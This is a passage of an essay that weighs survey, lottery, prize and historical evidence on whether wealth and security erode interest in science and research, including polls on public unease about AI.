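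*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, with no country's average below the midpoint. People with higher incomes trusted scientists slightly more. Trust was relatively low in Russia and several other former Soviet countries, although Nisbet and Nisbet had found former Soviet and Eastern Bloc countries among the most optimistic about science. People there may believe in what science can do but have less trust in scientists.

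Cologna and her colleagues also asked what scientists should work on. Respondents rated public health highest, at 4.49 out of 5, followed by energy and poverty, and rated military technology lowest, at 3.10. These answers fit Jones's argument that rich people still want medicine, although people in poor countries want it too.

### What growth does to one country

None of these comparisons shows what happens to a country as it grows richer. Seventeen of the nineteen most optimistic countries in Nisbet and Nisbet's analysis were post-Soviet or had Muslim majorities. Soviet governments taught people to identify progress with science, so Kazakhs and Germans may differ because of schooling rather than income. If so, higher incomes alone would not make Kazakhs think like Germans.

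Fu (2021), in *Attitudes Towards Science, Technology, and Surveillance in 49 Countries*, found that economic growth over the previous decade explained only 3 per cent of the variation in optimism between countries. Fu also warned against assuming that individuals follow the same pattern as countries. In the United States, for example, rich states tend to vote Democratic although rich people have tended to vote Republican. Nisbet and Nisbet found the same kind of reversal in attitudes to science, with optimism lower in more developed countries but higher among more economically secure people. The International Science Council, in *Public perceptions and understandings of science* (2020), doubted that any simple model could cover so many different scientific cultures.

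Bauer, Allum and Miller accepted that only repeated surveys in the same place could settle the matter. Those they had seen gave the hypothesis some support. Between 1992 and 2001, Eurobarometer surveys recorded rising knowledge of science and falling interest in it, which suggested that familiarity bred "disinterest". They also noted that the Eurobarometer changes contractors every five years, which can alter how often respondents answer "don't know". Europeans have not turned against science since then. In 2021, 86 per cent of people in the European Union told the Eurobarometer that science's overall influence on society was positive.

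The longest record comes from the United States, where the National Science Foundation has asked people since 1979 whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its harms. About seven in ten have consistently said yes. In 1985 about four in five Americans agreed that the government should support research that advances knowledge even if it brings no immediate benefit, and slightly more agreed in 2018. Americans did not become noticeably less supportive of science over the first forty years of the record, although income per person rose by more than 80 per cent. These surveys cannot rule out a loss of interest at much higher incomes, because most Americans were already comfortable in 1979 and respondents can express support without giving anything up for it.

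Research spending is a stricter test. South Korea spent less than 1 per cent of its output on research and development in 1980, when it was still fairly poor, and about 5 per cent in the early 2020s. Companies trying to outdo foreign rivals paid for most of this research, so the increase is better evidence of competition than of the public's love of knowledge. It still shows that a country can devote a growing share of its income to research while getting rich very quickly.

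### Religion as a rival explanation

Roland Bénabou, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni think religion explains much of why some societies are more open to new ideas than others. In *Religion and Innovation* (2015), they used World Values Survey data from 1980 to 2005 to compare five measures of religiosity, such as belief and attendance at services, with eleven measures of openness to innovation, including attitudes to science, risk and new ideas, and whether people wanted children to be imaginative. Among people surveyed in the same country and year, those who were more religious were less open on nearly every measure, so differences in national wealth cannot explain the result.

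*Forbidden Fruits*, a companion study, found that more religious countries produce fewer patents per person, as do more religious American states. It explains this with a model in which discoveries raise output but sometimes weaken religious belief, and a government decides whether to let them spread. In the model, a society can end up secular with unrestricted science, or very religious with stagnant knowledge. It can also keep both science and religion if religious leaders adapt their doctrine, as they have in the United States. But if inequality grows, the religious rich may ally with the religious poor to block discoveries that threaten their beliefs.

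Their explanation implies the opposite of Stent's prediction. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued in *Sacred and Secular* (2004) that people become less religious as their lives become more secure. If both sets of findings hold, security should gradually make people more open to innovation. The communities that Shlegeris imagines, which use AI to protect their beliefs, would be an exception.

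Religious people are not consistently more hostile to science, though. Nisbet and Nisbet also found that devout people were less optimistic about science, but that people in Muslim-majority countries were more optimistic. Cologna and her colleagues found that religious people trusted scientists slightly more on average, and clearly more in Turkey, Bangladesh and Malaysia. Many Muslims see no conflict between science and the Quran. What people's religion teaches about science may therefore matter more than how devout they are. Those teachings can become more or less favorable to science without any change in wealth.

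### Polls about AI

Polls about AI show much more unease than polls about science. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in October 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, a Quinnipiac University poll from September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

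A person who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want it to arrive eventually, and may want other research to speed up. In National Science Foundation surveys from the mid-2010s, long before AI became a public issue, about half of Americans agreed that science makes life change too fast, but a clear majority thought its benefits outweighed its harms. The unease about AI is also too recent to be an effect of wealth, since Americans were about as rich before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 as just after.

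In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This looks like the post-industrial pattern, but Asia includes Singapore and South Korea, which are as rich as much of Europe. Ipsos also surveys people online, so in poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Office workers in rich countries may also have more to lose from AI than farmers or builders elsewhere.

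Nervousness doesn't fit Stent's theory well. His contented islanders lose interest in progress because nothing threatens them, while Americans who fear for their jobs or their lives are reacting to a loss of security.

### What lottery winners do

Lotteries let researchers observe how people behave, rather than what they tell surveys, when they suddenly need money less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players through official records for up to ten years after they won. People who buy more tickets win more often and may differ from others in other ways, so the economists compared only players who had the same chances. For example, they compared 1,509 people who each won exactly one fixed prize in a December 1990 draw for holders of a special savings account, because luck alone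 decided the size of each prize.

A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, cut a winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5 per cent. It shortened the average working week by 1.3 hours and made winners two percentage points less likely to have a job. The effect came almost at once and lasted. Winners of all ages and levels of education responded in much the same way, and their spouses also worked a little less.

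Lottery winners did not stop working, and they were no more likely than others to change their employer, industry or occupation. Earlier studies had found that windfalls encouraged people to start businesses, but in Sweden a large prize lowered income from self-employment by 7.7 per cent. In an older survey of 420 Swedish winners, the sociologists Bengt Furåker and Anna Hedenus found that most had kept working as before.

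These prizes were large compared with a year's pay but not with a lifetime's. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that the average player could expect about 4.7 million kronor in remaining earnings, pensions and savings. Winning a million kronor raised this total by 21 per cent and cut after-tax earnings by 3.6 per cent. The predicted effect of a much larger prize depends on how one extends this pattern. A prize of 28 million kronor, or nearly $4 million, would make the average player about seven times as rich. If each million had the same effect as the first, the winner would stop working. If equal percentage increases in wealth had equal effects, earnings would fall by only about 31 per cent. The larger prizes in the study weakly support the second prediction, but hardly any were big enough to test it.

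Probably few of the winners were scientists, and the records do not show how people spent their extra free time. The results count against the idea that adults work only because they have to. But people may keep a job for company, routine or status, so the results do not show that they want progress.

### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

The Fields Medal comes with little money, about 15,000 Canadian dollars, but winning it is one of the greatest ambitions a mathematician can have. Only people aged 40 or under can win, so most winners have decades of work ahead. In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared medallists with contenders, similarly productive mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not this one. The two groups published at about the same rate until the year of the award, but afterwards the medallists published noticeably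 less.

The medallists became more adventurous, moving much more often into subjects far from their earlier work, sometimes outside mathematics. Borjas and Doran estimate that these moves account for about half of the fall in publications, because learning a new subject takes time. David Mumford, who won in 1974 for work in algebraic geometry, later studied how computers could interpret images. Stephen Smale, a 1966 winner, worked on economics and the theory of computation.

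The other half might come from a loss of drive or from the committees and lectures that fame brings. There were only about fifty winners by 2010, too few to separate these causes well. Counting papers also misses much of what matters, since a mathematician who no longer needs to impress anyone can spend years on one hard problem. Some medallists evidently still cared about mathematics in 2026, when 25 of them protested about how AI companies treat it.

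Stent might reply that medallists tell us nothing about most people, because mathematicians who win the medal must already have had exceptional drive. He would be partly right, since the study provides little evidence about people who would have become mathematicians only for the salary. It does show that success can let people who are both very curious and very ambitious follow their curiosity without having to serve their ambition.

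### Scientists who needed no salary

Before universities and governments employed many scientists, much of science depended on people with private money. Robert Boyle, who helped found modern chemistry, was a son of one of the richest men in Ireland. Lord Rayleigh did much of his research in a laboratory at his country house and won a Nobel Prize in 1904 after helping discover argon.

Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that, as a medical student, he made little effort to learn medicine once he realised his father would leave him enough to live on in comfort. That security also gave him the time to do science, and he spent more than twenty years collecting evidence for his theory of evolution. He still cared about his standing, and hurried his theory into print in 1858 after learning that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same idea.

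Henry Cavendish seems to have lacked even that motive. He was among the richest people in Britain, avoided company, and spent his days on experiments. In 1798 he measured the density of the Earth to within about 1 per cent of the modern value. He never published most of his work on electricity, and other scientists rediscovered several of his results before James Clerk Maxwell edited Cavendish's notes in 1879. Stent doubted that he would have done any science alone on an island, but Cavendish worked in fairly similar isolation in London.

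These men refute the claim that curiosity needs hardship. They do not show that curiosity is common among comfortable people, because historians remember the few rich people who did science rather than the many who did not. A few curious people might be enough to keep research going, but Broderick's forecast that science would become a popular pastime requires far more.

### Growing up with security

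Stent's theory is about upbringing, so rich people's children are a better test of it than lottery winners and medallists, who became secure as adults. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alexander Bell, Raj Chetty and three colleagues linked patents to tax records. Children of parents in the top 1 per cent of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in mathematical ability at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. Meeting inventors while growing up seemed to matter a great deal.

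Wealth brings good schools and useful contacts as well as security, so the tenfold difference does not measure the effect of security alone. But if comfort weakened drive as strongly as Stent believed, the most comfortable children should not have been so far ahead. The Swedish lotteries separate the effect of money from the effects of these other advantages. In an earlier study, Cesarini and colleagues found that parents' prizes had almost no effect on their children's school results or skills.

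The children of the American rich still grow up among people who admire success, and their parents often push them hard to match it. After a transition, no parent would need to prepare a child for a career, and there might be no working inventors left for a child to meet. The other comparisons also depend on conditions that might not last. The Swedish winners kept jobs that somebody needed to do, the medallists moved into fields where a newcomer could still find something new, and Darwin had a rival he could beat.

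Retired people in rich countries are the largest group who already live without needing to work. Older Americans watch an average of more than four hours of television a day, and few take up research. Poor health and tiredness explain some of this, and most have little scientific training. Some do study or volunteer in scientific projects once they have the time. But if people after a singularity spent their time as today's retirees do, most would still mildly approve of science but leave research to others.
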